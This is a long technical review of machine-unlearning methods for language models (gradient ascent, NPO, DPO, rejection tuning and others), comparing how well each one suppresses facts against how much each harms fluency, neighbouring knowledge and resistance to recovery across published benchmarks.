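*Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes a method that leaves the true answer out of training, even as a rejected answer. The model answers each forget prompt several times, a preference model picks the best reply, and the model trains on it. Repeating this many times narrows the range of answers until the old ones disappear. AltPO's ablation doesn't rule this out, because it used a fixed set of alternatives instead of sampling new ones from the model as it changed.

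### Likelihood displacement

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' changes in log-probability, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training makes the preferred answer $e^{10}$ times less likely and the rejected one $e^{40}$ times less likely. The gap is then 30, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this fall in the preferred answer's likelihood "likelihood displacement".

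DPO commonly makes the preferred answer less likely too. On the smallest Pythia model, as described earlier, the preferred answer's log-probability fell by 11.9. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites about a dozen papers that report the effect. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), Yang, Jiang and colleagues found it in a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, on both training and test data. It also occurs in models that handle images as well as text. In *ACPO* (2026), the preferred answer briefly became more likely under DPO, then steadily less likely.

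The lost probability moves to other outputs, and the preference pairs don't directly specify which ones. Razin and colleagues studied this in the simplest possible case, one prompt with two one-word answers. They trained OLMo, a model with 1 billion weights, to prefer "No" to "Never" in response to a statement. Averaged over ten prompts, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most, an outcome they call catastrophic. When they trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but they call this outcome benign because the gains went to variants such as "yes" in lower case.

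This differs from the earlier finding that equal and opposite pushes on two words in the same context leave all the other logits unchanged, because that derivation applies to training only the last layer. In a real model, training also changes the internal summary $h$ of the text. If each word $v$ has a vector $W_v$ and its logit is $W_v \cdot h$, DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_w - W_l$, which raises the logit of every word whose vector has a positive dot product with that direction.

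A made-up example with one number per word shows how "Yes" can win. Let "Yes" be 2, "No" be −2 and "Never" be −3, with lower numbers for more negative meanings. The direction from "Never" to "No" is $-2 - (-3) = 1$. A small step $\eta$ in that direction changes the logits by $+2\eta$ for "Yes", $-2\eta$ for "No" and $-3\eta$ for "Never". This widens the gap between "No" and "Never" as intended, but it also raises "Yes" relative to both.

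The effect is therefore worst when the preferred and rejected answers are alike. For longer answers, Razin and colleagues measure this with a score called CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal summaries over all positions in the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - H_w \cdot H_w$$

They ranked the pairs in a large preference dataset by this score and trained models on different parts of the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability when models trained on higher-scoring pairs, and gained probability with the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of words the two answers shared did not predict the loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also links displacement to how similar the model's representations of the two answers are.

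Razin and colleagues used DPO to train a Llama 3 chat model to refuse more unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. For most of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals. The model became less likely to give either one and more likely to comply with the request.

### Could displacement damage fluency in suppression?

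In each of those failures the model still wrote fluently, whether it answered "Yes" or complied with a dangerous request. Displacement harms fluency only if the lost probability moves to broken text. In suppression, it could instead move to at least two kinds of fluent text. One is a third occupation for Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, which would be harmless. The other is a paraphrase of the true answer, which would defeat the purpose of suppression.

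Fluency should be most at risk when the replacement answer loses probability and training keeps pushing down the true answer for a long time, as it does with a small $\beta$. The model then has no readable answer to give instead, much as under NPO. A weak retain loss would make this more likely.

AltPO's alternatives look risky at first, since they are so similar to the true answers. But length also matters in the CHES score. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had a rejected answer longer than the preferred one. For a rough estimate, suppose the internal summaries within an answer have an inner product of 1 with each other and of $c$ with those of the other answer. For answers of $n_w$ and $n_l$ tokens,

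$$\text{CHES} \approx n_w\,(c\,n_l - n_w)$$

For a true answer of 25 tokens, this is positive only when $c$ exceeds 1 if the alternative is the same length, but when $c$ exceeds 0.24 if the alternative is a 6-token refusal. On this estimate, short refusals carry the greater risk of displacement, even though their meaning is nothing like that of the true answer. That would fit IdkPO's broken replies on the larger forget sets and the instability that TOFU reports with the original DPO objective.

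But no published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would track the replacement answer's probability and the quality of the replies during suppression. Li and colleagues come closest, but they tracked probability only under gradient ascent and NPO, neither of which has a replacement answer. IdkPO's failures could equally come from the large weight changes that Mekala and colleagues suspect, without any displacement.

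Researchers have proposed several remedies for preference training in general. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number slightly below one. This raises the preferred answer's probability but narrows the gap between the two answers, and in suppression it would weaken the part of the loss that makes the model forget. Adding ordinary training on the preferred answer looks more suitable. In a toy case in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the probabilities of both answers fell to zero under DPO, and this addition prevented it. It also stopped the fall in refusals in the safety experiment by Razin and colleagues, though removing the pairs with high CHES scores worked better. A retain loss can't fully substitute for this addition, because it trains the model on other questions and doesn't raise the replacement answer's probability.

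## The methods compared on the same tests

To test fairly whether gradient ascent harms fluency more than preference methods do, a study has to apply them to the same model and the same facts, and compare fluency at equal levels of suppression. Otherwise, the method that changes the model least will seem to preserve fluency best. For example, gradient ascent with a learning rate near zero would leave fluency almost unchanged because it would barely change the model, so it would not suppress the facts either.

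Published comparisons usually include one setting per method, and these settings rarely produce the same amount of forgetting. In a few cases the amounts happen to match, and those results are more useful than the overall rankings.

### RWKU: one person at a time

Jin and colleagues made Llama 3, with 8 billion weights, forget one famous person at a time and averaged the results over 100 people. Each method made three passes over its training text, without a retain set. They searched for a suitable learning rate for each method between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$. These are the results when they trained all of the model's weights:

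| Model | All forget prompts | Blanks | Questions | Neighbouring facts | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.6 | 85.9 | 76.4 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 705.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 39.1 | 31.6 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 705.1 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 33.4 | 21.0 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 712.2 |
| DPO | 41.9 | 46.3 | 38.5 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 725.9 |
| Rejection tuning | 33.1 | 72.7 | 13.4 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 588.1 |

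The first three columns measure how much of the true answer still appears in the model's replies, so lower is better. The first column also covers the trick questions. Factuality is a score on general quiz questions from the TriviaQA collection.

Gradient ascent and DPO reached the same level of forgetting, 41.9. Gradient ascent had no measurable effect on fluency, while DPO raised it by 20 points. DPO did much worse on the other measures. Its score for neighbouring facts fell from 90.7 to 55.2, compared with 79.0 for gradient ascent, and its factuality score fell by half.

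NPO forgot more than DPO and did less harm to neighbouring facts and to factuality. Rejection tuning is hard to rank against the other methods by a single number, because its average of 33.1 combines a score of 13.4 on questions with 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank items.

Small differences in fluency mean little here because Jin and colleagues used one fixed random seed and give no error bars. They also told the original model, without further training, to act as if it did not know the person, and its fluency score was 705.0.

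### Rejection tuning's low fluency score

Rejection tuning's n-gram entropy score of 588.1 is too low to be noise, but short replies lower the score just as repetitive ones do. It would fall this far if every reply shrank to slightly less than half its original length.

The same models probably did not produce broken text, judging by their other scores. On Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems that the model solves by writing out its steps, rejection tuning scored 41.4, compared with 42.3 for the original model. The loss on passages unrelated to the forgotten person was 226.6, slightly better than the original 230.4, so the model still predicted ordinary prose well.

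Factuality even rose, to 59.3. It is measured by F1, which penalises extra words. A correct one-word answer scores 1 on its own but about 0.18 inside a ten-word sentence. Shorter answers would raise this score, while widespread refusal would lower it. The most likely explanation is that the model began giving shorter answers, though only the replies themselves could confirm this.

The same scoring rule could exaggerate DPO's loss of factuality if DPO made the model wordier, and the model's higher entropy hints that it did. But wordiness can't explain the loss of neighbouring facts, because extra words don't affect that score. Jin and colleagues blame the training itself, which rewards the model for making things up about a person.

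### Why gradient ascent came off so lightly

The conditions here were much milder than in the earlier sections, which may explain why these numbers seem to contradict the gibberish reported there. Training was short and targeted one person rather than ten or twenty invented authors. The search over learning rates presumably also excluded settings that broke the model. The 50 test instructions are everyday requests unrelated to the forgotten person, where damage is least likely to appear. These explanations are inferences, but the later experiments with more people and higher learning rates fit them well.

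Sample replies to forget prompts give a different impression from the fluency scores. Models trained to forget Paris Hilton were asked to name Conrad Hilton's great-granddaughter. The DPO model, which had the highest fluency score, kept repeating "Barron Hilton Jr.'s daughter". The gradient ascent model still answered "Paris Hilton", and the NPO model named Paris Bennett, a contestant on *American Idol*. In a reply about the businessman Mark Cuban, the NPO model wrote that "Mark Zuckerberg, not Mark Zuckerberg, is the correct answer." A handful of samples can't establish how common such failures are.

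The choice of training text also matters. Jin and colleagues repeated gradient ascent using the people's Wikipedia descriptions instead of biographies written by the model, and with four passes instead of three. Forgetting was almost the same, at 41.4, but the score for neighbouring facts fell to 68.1 and factuality to 41.9. The loss on unrelated passages rose from 230 to 766, whereas with the model's own biographies it had stayed at 231.

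The same method can be nearly harmless or quite destructive at the same level of forgetting, depending on what it trains on. Fluency fell only to 692.4, a small drop for a model that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

### Phi-3 and LoRA

The methods ranked differently on Phi-3 Mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. Gradient ascent lowered the forgetting score from 51.8 to 21.6, NPO to 23.8 and DPO to 26.6, which are close enough to compare the methods on other measures. Fluency was 697.0, 691.5 and 704.3 respectively, all within 15 points of the original 705.8. DPO still did the most harm to neighbouring facts (40.1, against about 50 for the other two and 58.3 originally). Factuality hardly changed under any method, but it started at only 15.1, so it had little room to fall.

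Rejection tuning left this model's forgetting score almost unchanged at 51.7, but fluency fell to 693.7. The very low fluency it produced on Llama 3 is therefore not a general property of the method, or at least not at every strength of training.

Jin and colleagues also tried LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains small additional matrices instead. LoRA generally suppressed less and damaged less. On Llama 3 it produced two more near-ties:

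| Method, with LoRA | All forget prompts | Neighbouring facts | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 61.3 | 85.3 | 52.8 | 697.3 |
| Rejection tuning | 60.5 | 81.9 | 58.2 | 667.7 |
| DPO | 69.5 | 85.6 | 55.5 | 702.7 |
| NPO | 69.7 | 86.7 | 54.0 | 707.3 |

DPO no longer damaged factuality, but it also caused far less forgetting. At this strength, DPO and NPO were hard to tell apart. Gradient ascent scored 30 points higher than rejection tuning on fluency, though terse replies could again explain the gap.

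### Ten people and two learning rates

The results change when a model has to forget several people at once. *Unlearning That Lasts*, the paper that proposes JensUn, repeats the RWKU test on Phi-3 Mini with ten people together and a stricter measure of forgetting. Other language models write nine paraphrases of each question, and the testers ask these with and without three unrelated question-answer pairs before them. A fact counts as forgotten only if Gemini 2.5 Flash judges that the model failed every time.

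Two methods that look like a matched pair on one measure may differ on a stricter one. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, DPO and NPO both scored 22.5 by word overlap, but under the worst-case test the DPO model still retained 48.2 per cent of the answers and the NPO model 55.4 per cent.

| Method | Blanks still answered (%) | Questions still answered (%) | Retained facts, questions (%) | N-gram entropy | Win rate |
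|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.0 | 78.6 | 60.8 | 708 | 50 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 69 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 22.3 | 22.1 | 40.4 | 612 | 42 |
| NPO | 55.4 | 50.4 | 38.0 | 738 | 48 |
| DPO | 48.2 | 42.0 | 24.4 | 722 | 20 |
| Rejection tuning | 89.1 | 74.8 | 59.2 | 670 | 48 |

In this test, gradient ascent at a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-8}$ left the model producing almost nothing useful. At $3 \times 10^{-8}$, the model still remembered most of the facts, answering 73.3 per cent of the blanks and 68.7 per cent of the questions. These learning rates differ by a factor of only about 2.3, so a researcher who tries just a few could easily report gradient ascent as harmless or as catastrophic.

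DPO and NPO had an advantage over plain gradient ascent because they used retain data and it did not. With a retain loss added, gradient ascent forgot far more than NPO, kept slightly more of the neighbouring facts and had a win rate only six points lower. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that NPO is the gentler choice, although the six-point gap over 300 requests may reflect a real difference.

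DPO's entropy again rose above the original model's, but its win rate was only 20. The win rate also reflects accuracy, so the low score probably comes from invented content in varied sentences rather than bad grammar. This is consistent with the fall in factuality on Llama 3. NPO forgot slightly less than DPO, but the same judge rated its replies much higher.

Rejection tuning barely suppressed any knowledge, as in the original RWKU test on this model. The tuned model's entropy was 38 points lower than the original model's, but its win rate was nearly at parity, which is some evidence that the lower entropy doesn't reflect worse text. But the update was so weak that this result may not hold for stronger rejection tuning.

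### Thirty people and beyond

Gradient ascent collapsed when used to make Llama 3 forget 30 people, even though Jin and colleagues had cut the training to two passes and lowered the learning rates to prevent this. Rejection tuning stayed stable up to 50 people and had no large effect on neighbouring facts.

DPO and NPO did not collapse, but they also failed to complete the suppression, so their stability at this scale is only weak evidence that they do little damage to the model. A forget set of 30 biographies involves many more updates than a forget set about one person. Biographies also share a lot of wording, such as where and when somebody was born, so the updates that make these common phrases less likely probably add up.

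JensUn held up better when the number of people increased from 10 to 20 without new tuning. The share of questions the model still answered rose from 6.1 to 16.9 per cent, and its win rate stayed above 50 per cent.

### One request after another

A company would usually receive deletion requests over time. Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, study what happens when a model must forget one set of data after another. Each round does some damage, and they call the total "accumulative decline". They also describe "cascading degradation", in which earlier rounds make later ones more harmful.

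Successive requests to suppress knowledge often concern similar material, so training on the first also makes the model less sure of the material in the second. The developer still applies the full training to the second request, which pushes down answers that were already improbable.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues tested this on TOFU with NPO and, apparently, a retain loss, suppressing five forget sets in succession. The probabilities of the answers in later sets had already fallen substantially before the researchers reached those sets. For comparison, they also suppressed each set separately, starting from the original model each time, and matched the level of forgetting. Suppressing the sets in succession lost more utility per round, and the gap widened. The comparison is properly matched, but it is between schedules rather than methods, and it measures general utility rather than fluency.

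They also prove a version of the effect for gradient ascent on logistic regression. If two forget sets are correlated, suppressing one first makes the model's scores change more when the other is suppressed. This is consistent with gradient ascent pushing hardest on tokens that are already improbable.

NPO's results should depend heavily on which model serves as the reference, because NPO reduces an answer's weight as its probability falls relative to that model. If the developer uses the latest version of the model as the reference for each new request, the ratio $r$ returns to 1 and the reduction is lost. If the developer keeps the original model as the reference, a partly forgotten answer would start with a smaller weight. This follows from the formula, but the experiment did not test it.

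Their remedy, ALKN, strengthens the model's memory of the forget set and then subtracts the change, much like the extrapolation method described earlier. It sets softer targets for material the model has partly forgotten, and steers different requests towards different weights. They report that it keeps more than 95 per cent of the model's utility, and that some other methods lose all of it.

Li, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *MLUBench*, ran successive requests on models that handle images as well as text. (This is a different Li from the one who tested the squeezing effect.) Their benchmark has 127 well-known subjects, including films, buildings and animals, divided into four requests. GPT-4o judged how well the model refused forget prompts and how correctly it answered the questions it should still answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1. These are the scores on material from the first request,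 for a LLaVA model with 7 billion weights:

| Method and score | After request 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, refusal | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Gradient ascent, correct answers | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO, refusal | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO, correct answers | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rejection tuning, refusal | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
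| Rejection tuning, correct answers | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The refusal score puts gradient ascent and NPO at a disadvantage, because neither method trains a model to refuse, and an invented answer scores zero. Counting correct answers is a fairer comparison. NPO gave no correct answers by the second request, so it broke down at least as fast as gradient ascent. Rejection tuning lost about half of its correct answers over the four requests, as the model refused more and more questions it should have answered.

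Li and colleagues also print replies from a model trained by gradient ascent with a retain loss. Asked who directed a well-known film, the model gave a coherent but evasive answer after one round and repetitive nonsense after three. Part of this decline may be specific to models that process images, since training only the visual components also ruined the answers. The benchmark therefore can't show how many rounds a text-only model could go through before its answers broke down.

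LUMoE, Li and colleagues' method, avoids the accumulation by never changing the original weights. It trains a separate LoRA adapter to refuse for each unlearning request, and another model selects which adapter to switch on for each incoming question. Both scores stayed at 0.88 or above throughout. LUMoE only suppresses the knowledge, since the original model still contains all of it.

### A comparison with no common ground

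*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) appears to confirm the usual view of gradient ascent and NPO. It tested both on RWKU with a Llama 3.2 model of 3 billion weights, measuring forgetting by the average probability of the original answer and damage by perplexity on held-out text. On the fill-in-the-blank questions, gradient ascent cut the probability from 39.7 to 1.6 per cent but raised perplexity from 12.9 to 976, while NPO kept perplexity at 12.9.

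NPO, however, had hardly suppressed anything. The original answer still had an average probability of 39.1 per cent, and on the trick questions its probability was slightly higher than before. This version of NPO trained only parts of three layers. When Lin and colleagues used NPO to train the whole model, the probability fell only to 35.9 per cent, and perplexity rose to 13.2. Because gradient ascent suppressed far too much and NPO very little, their perplexities don't show how much fluency each method loses for the same amount of suppression.

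ZeroUnlearn edits a few weight matrices so that a prompt about the knowledge to be forgotten leads to a neutral internal state, such as the one that ends a text. On these blanks it reached 35.7 per cent with a perplexity of 13.2, indistinguishable from full NPO.

### Near-complete forgetting on one dataset

Another experiment in *Unlearning That Lasts* provides the best set of near-matches. It uses the LPF (Less Prominent Facts) dataset, which has 100 forget questions about five historical events, including the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The model is again Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, and every method except plain gradient ascent had retain data.

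| Method | Facts still known (%) | Retained facts (%) | N-gram entropy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 60.1 | 637 | 50 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| JensUn | 0 | 56.0 | 625 | 48 |
| Refusal training with KL loss | 1 | 51.3 | 600 | 36 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 2 | 46.8 | 442 | 22 |
| NPO | 6 | 44.8 | 447 | 27 |
| DPO | 32 | 54.3 | 628 | 42 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 50.4 | 101 | 10 |

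When forgetting is nearly complete, NPO and gradient ascent with a retain loss score almost the same on every measure. NPO has a slightly higher win rate but leaves slightly more of the knowledge in the model. These results give little support to the idea that NPO protects fluency, at least when gradient ascent also uses retain data.

The refusal method in the table is effectively rejection tuning, because KL divergence from a fixed text is the same as the ordinary prediction loss. Models trained with it forgot as much as those trained by gradient ascent with a retain loss and wrote clearly better text, with a win rate of 36 against 22, but they were still far behind the original model.

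JensUn also trains towards a refusal, "No idea", but uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two distributions. If $q$ is the current probability of the next refusal token, the total push on the logits is

$$\text{KL: } 2(1-q), \qquad \text{Jensen-Shannon: } q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

At $q = 0.001$, the ordinary loss gives a push of about 2, while JensUn's gives 0.007. JensUn's push peaks at about 0.31, when $q$ is near 0.3. The difference between the losses matters most at the start of training, when refusals are very unlikely and the penalty for drifting from the original model has no effect because the model hasn't drifted yet. A strong first push can do damage that later training doesn't repair.

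The paper that introduced JensUn reported its near-perfect win rate. In the TOFU test by Yüce and colleagues, described earlier, its win rate fell to 11. A bounded loss evidently does not guarantee readable text on another dataset with other settings.

DPO and SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the original model as a reference, both left 32 per cent of the facts. DPO's text was nearly as good as the original model's, but SimNPO's was close to ruined. Of the two, only DPO gives the model another answer to prefer, so the result agrees with AltPO's ablations on TOFU.

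Forgetting may not be the main cause of the bad text in some of these rows. When the researchers gave the retain loss more weight in gradient ascent, the share of facts still known rose from 0 to 67 per cent, but the win rate stayed between 18 and 31 and was lowest at the highest weight. The model's accuracy on the retain set rose well above its original level, so it was learning the retain answers. Those answers are single words or short phrases, and training on them may have spoiled longer replies. On the retain set, JensUn only trains the model to reproduce its original probabilities, which avoids this problem.

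Lin and colleagues provide another comparison at near-complete suppression, using 1,000 facts from a model-editing dataset. Gradient ascent reduced the probability of the original answers to zero, with a perplexity above 1,000. Ordinary fine-tuning towards a replacement output also reached zero, with a perplexity of 64 on Llama 3.2 and 715 on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights. The gradient-based version of ZeroUnlearn reached zero on Llama 3.2 with a perplexity of 13.1, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.6 to 12.4 per cent. Plain gradient ascent is therefore the worst of these methods for suppressing many facts almost completely, but training towards a replacement can also damage the model.

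The matched results for DPO all involve partial suppression, with scores falling from 79.6 to 41.9 on RWKU and from 76 to 32 on LPF. At that level, a model trained with DPO writes at least as fluently as one trained with gradient ascent, but it loses more accuracy on RWKU. None of these experiments tested DPO at near-complete suppression, where gradient ascent and NPO did most of their damage.

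## Is damaged text the price of suppressing information?

The damage at near-complete suppression suggests that a model can't lose information without also losing some of its ability to write. The argument for that view has four premises and a conclusion:

1. To suppress a fact, training must lower the probability of the words that convey it.
2. Probabilities add up to one, so other words must gain what these words lose.
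3. A loss that only penalises the true answer doesn't determine which words gain.
4. The same weights serve many prompts, so the change also affects other text.
5. The quality of the model's text therefore suffers.

The premises are broadly true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

### How far must the answer fall?

A model that withholds a fact must give revealing replies a low probability, but unlearning need not push the probability of every true answer towards zero, as gradient ascent does. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) measured how probable the true answers in TOFU's forget set are to a retrained model. (This is a different Lu from the one who studied refusals in safety training.) The probabilities varied widely between questions, because the retained data helps with some answers much more than with others. If the retrained model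 is the ideal, some answers should lose a lot of probability and others only a little.

### Other words must gain, but they can form good sentences

In TOFU, one question is which book by an invented author, Edward Patrick Sullivan, best reflects his father's work as a radiologist. The original model gives the correct title. The retrained model was never trained on the answer and gives a made-up title, *The X-Ray of Shadows*. This reply is readable, and Lu and colleagues found no gibberish in any of the retrained model's replies to forget prompts.

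So a model can lack the information and still write well. If damaged text is a tradeoff, developers accept it because altering a finished model takes less compute than retraining it.

### A penalty leaves the outcome open

Lu and colleagues also looked at a collapsed model, which answered the question about Sullivan by repeating "keen". The original model gave this reply a log-probability of −1.50, against −1.00 for the retrained model's reply. A rule that favours replies with the lowest probability under the original model would therefore rank the gibberish higher. This is only an analogy for gradient ascent, which scores the probability of the true answer, not the model's replies. Under gradient ascent, a model that replies "keen keen keen" and one that invents a title get the same score if they give the true answer the same probability.

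They then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to forget 20 authors, and counted gibberish in its replies to prompts about those authors. Overlap is the share of the true answer's words that appear, in order, in the model's reply.

| Model | Gibberish, forget prompts (%) | Overlap, forget prompts | Overlap, retain prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
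| Gradient ascent | 100 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, retain loss | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| NPO | 23.6 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| DPO with a refusal | 0 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| DareU | 4.1 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Adding a retain loss to gradient ascent cut the gibberish from 100 per cent to zero, and overlap on forget prompts ended close to the retrained model's. The retain answers contain nothing about the forgotten authors, but training on them apparently kept the model writing sentences. But in the AltPO tests on the same benchmark, the same combination ruined almost every reply about the forgotten authors. Lu and colleagues made just one pass over the data, which may explain part of the difference.

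### Shared weights spread the change

In *Confess What You Know*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how far the change spreads. They taught a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model facts about TOFU's invented authors, then used gradient ascent to suppress five facts about each of 20 authors. After 60 updates, the average probability of the suppressed answers had fallen from 0.995 to 0.312. The probability of correct answers about the 180 other authors, none of whom appeared in the forget set, had also fallen, from 0.995 to 0.658.

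The change also spreads within a sentence. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) applied NPO only to the words that carry the private fact, but the loss on the other words in the same answers also rose.

Xu and colleagues traced the strongest connections inside their models and found a possible reason. In the gradient ascent and NPO models, some connections tied to the form of the question had become stronger, for instance in questions of the type "How does ... background ...?" Their own method instead weakened connections to the private names. They take this to mean that gradient ascent and NPO over-forget a type of question. The evidence is pictures of individual examples, which illustrate the idea more than they confirm it.

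But because the weights are shared, training on some answers can also improve others. In the gibberish test, training on answers about other authors improved the replies about the forgotten ones. The damage to the text depends on everything in the training that changes the weights, and on how long the penalty continues. The argument holds only if nothing else in the training shifts the probability removed from the suppressed answers towards readable text.

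### Does the damage come from having no target?

The main objection is that this further premise is false for methods that train the model on a good replacement answer. Models trained with ReLearn, which uses vague but relevant replies, stayed fluent, while those trained with gradient ascent or NPO did not. In the AltPO ablation, the same model wrote acceptable replies far more often when training included alternative answers. On this view, text breaks down because training suppresses an answer without supplying a replacement.

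The objection is mostly right, but a replacement answer doesn't guarantee fluent text. In the AltPO tests, DPO with a refusal produced broken replies.

A method also doesn't need to specify a replacement, and DareU, proposed by Lu and colleagues, has none. A small classifier first learns to guess which author's data a piece of text reflects. The model then answers forget prompts in its own words, and reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely if the classifier doesn't connect it with the author to be forgotten. Two penalties limit how far the model drifts, one on its replies to forget prompts and one on the retain set. About 4 per cent of the model's replies were gibberish, such as a list of near-identical book titles.

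The more fluent methods all push the model towards readable text, whether through a written answer, retain data or a limit on how far the model can drift.

### Has the cost moved elsewhere?

Defenders of the original argument can reply that the fluent methods have other drawbacks. They may suppress less, for example. The volunteers who rated replies for Xu and colleagues also scored forgetting out of 5, and gave gradient ascent 4.94, NPO 4.82 and ReLearn 4.30. Some of that gap is an artefact, because a reply consisting of "at" can't reveal anything. But users who want the private details would still get more of them from ReLearn.

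Another possibility is that the model refuses too much. When Kim and colleagues ran rejection tuning on TOFU without a retain loss, the overlap between the model's replies and the correct answers fell from 0.98 to 0.02 on retain prompts, which the model should still have answered. Yet when they supplied the correct answer word by word, the model still gave it an average probability of 0.68. This looks like blanket refusal by a model that retains most of the answers. The refusal version of DPO in the table above did much better, with an overlap of 0.80 on retain prompts.

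Fabrication is a third cost. DPO with false biographies kept the model fluent on RWKU but halved its factuality score.

The fluent methods can also take more work. DareU took 471 seconds on TOFU, compared with 31 for gradient ascent and 1,224 for retraining on the remaining data. ReLearn needed another language model to write and check the replacement answers. Data preparation and training took about four hours for one set of private details.

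Every method tested here has some of these drawbacks, but a better method can reduce them overall. On KnowUnDo, ReLearn suppressed somewhat less than gradient ascent with a retain loss, but it kept far more of the other knowledge and wrote almost as well as the original model. Gradient ascent would be the better choice there only if a single leaked answer were intolerable, and in that case the developer could take the model offline instead.

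### Broken text doesn't show that the knowledge is gone

Three kinds of test suggest that gibberish doesn't mean the information has been destroyed. If it did, some developers might accept the gibberish in order to remove the information.

Xu and colleagues changed the number format of a model's weights from float16 to bfloat16. Both use 16 bits per number, but bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16 values are 1/128 apart, while float16 values are 1/1024 apart. If suppression moved a weight from 1 to 1.003, float16 would keep most of the change, but bfloat16 would round the weight back to 1.

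After the switch, the forgetting rate, the share of answers counted as forgotten, fell from 0.93 to 0.84 for gradient ascent and from 0.88 to 0.72 for NPO. In the printed examples, most replies from these two methods were unreadable, but a few contained private details. Xu and colleagues infer that the two methods depend on very fine adjustments to the weights. ReLearn's rate barely changed, from 0.72 to 0.73. This is good evidence that ReLearn is stable, but not that it produces deeper forgetting, since gradient ascent still had the higher rate after the switch.

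Lu and colleagues instead trained the suppressed models on the forget set again and measured how quickly the answers returned. They returned quickly in the models suppressed with gradient ascent, NPO and the refusal version of DPO. Recovery was slower with DareU, and the retrained model was the most resistant. The gradient ascent model had produced only gibberish beforehand, but its fast recovery suggests that much of the knowledge had survived.

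The problem with this inference is that the test measures the gain in word overlap, and gradient ascent started from zero. The retrained model scores 0.38 without the facts, just by writing sentences of the right kind. The first part of the gradient ascent model's recovery may therefore be a return to ordinary grammar. DareU started at 0.41 and had less room to gain, which makes it look better in the comparison.

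In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) audited models after gradient ascent, rejection tuning, DPO and NPO, trying harder to get the suppressed answer than simply asking the question. They conclude that traces of the knowledge persist.

The clearest case is rejection tuning on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, which was trained to forget 30 famous people. Its replies to plain questions scored 0.456 for overlap with the true answers, down from 0.794 for the original model. Four of the seven audits raised the score to between 0.77 and 0.81. The model had evidently kept nearly all the knowledge and learned not to state it.

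Gradient ascent gave a more confusing result. The model scored 0.274 before the audits. The four audits that restored the refusing model's answers lowered this score, in one case to 0.014, while the other three raised it, at best to 0.538. Jin and colleagues had seen gradient ascent collapse with 30 people, so this model probably wrote badly too. Broken text makes it harder to check whether suppression has worked, because a model that can't produce a sensible reply can fail an audit even if it still holds the fact.

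The audit is less informative about the other methods. NPO's score on the same task was 0.869 before any audit, higher than the original model's, so it had not suppressed anything. The same was true of all twelve versions of Phi-3 Mini. On TOFU, where suppression did lower the scores, the audits recovered only a little. With ten authors to forget, for example, the score of a model trained to refuse rose from 0.212 to at most 0.317, while the original model scored 0.732.

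### Gibberish can reveal what was suppressed

Suppose a man asks a company to make its model forget an old court case. A journalist then asks the model about him and nine of his colleagues. The model answers normally about the colleagues but outputs "at at at" about him. The journalist now has good reason to think the man asked for something to be deleted, even without learning what happened in court.

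Lu and colleagues raise this concern about stock refusals, which make it obvious whose data the developer suppressed. Gibberish should be at least as conspicuous, since models refuse questions for many ordinary reasons. It doesn't have to be frequent to be noticed. If a model writes gibberish in reply to a quarter of the questions about one person and never about anyone else, someone who asks ten questions about that person has about a 94 per cent chance of seeing gibberish at least once, assuming that the replies are independent.

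Gibberish about a person can reveal that they made a request only if the model writes normally about other people. A retain loss that repairs the text everywhere except on the suppressed topic can therefore make a privacy leak worse while improving every general score.

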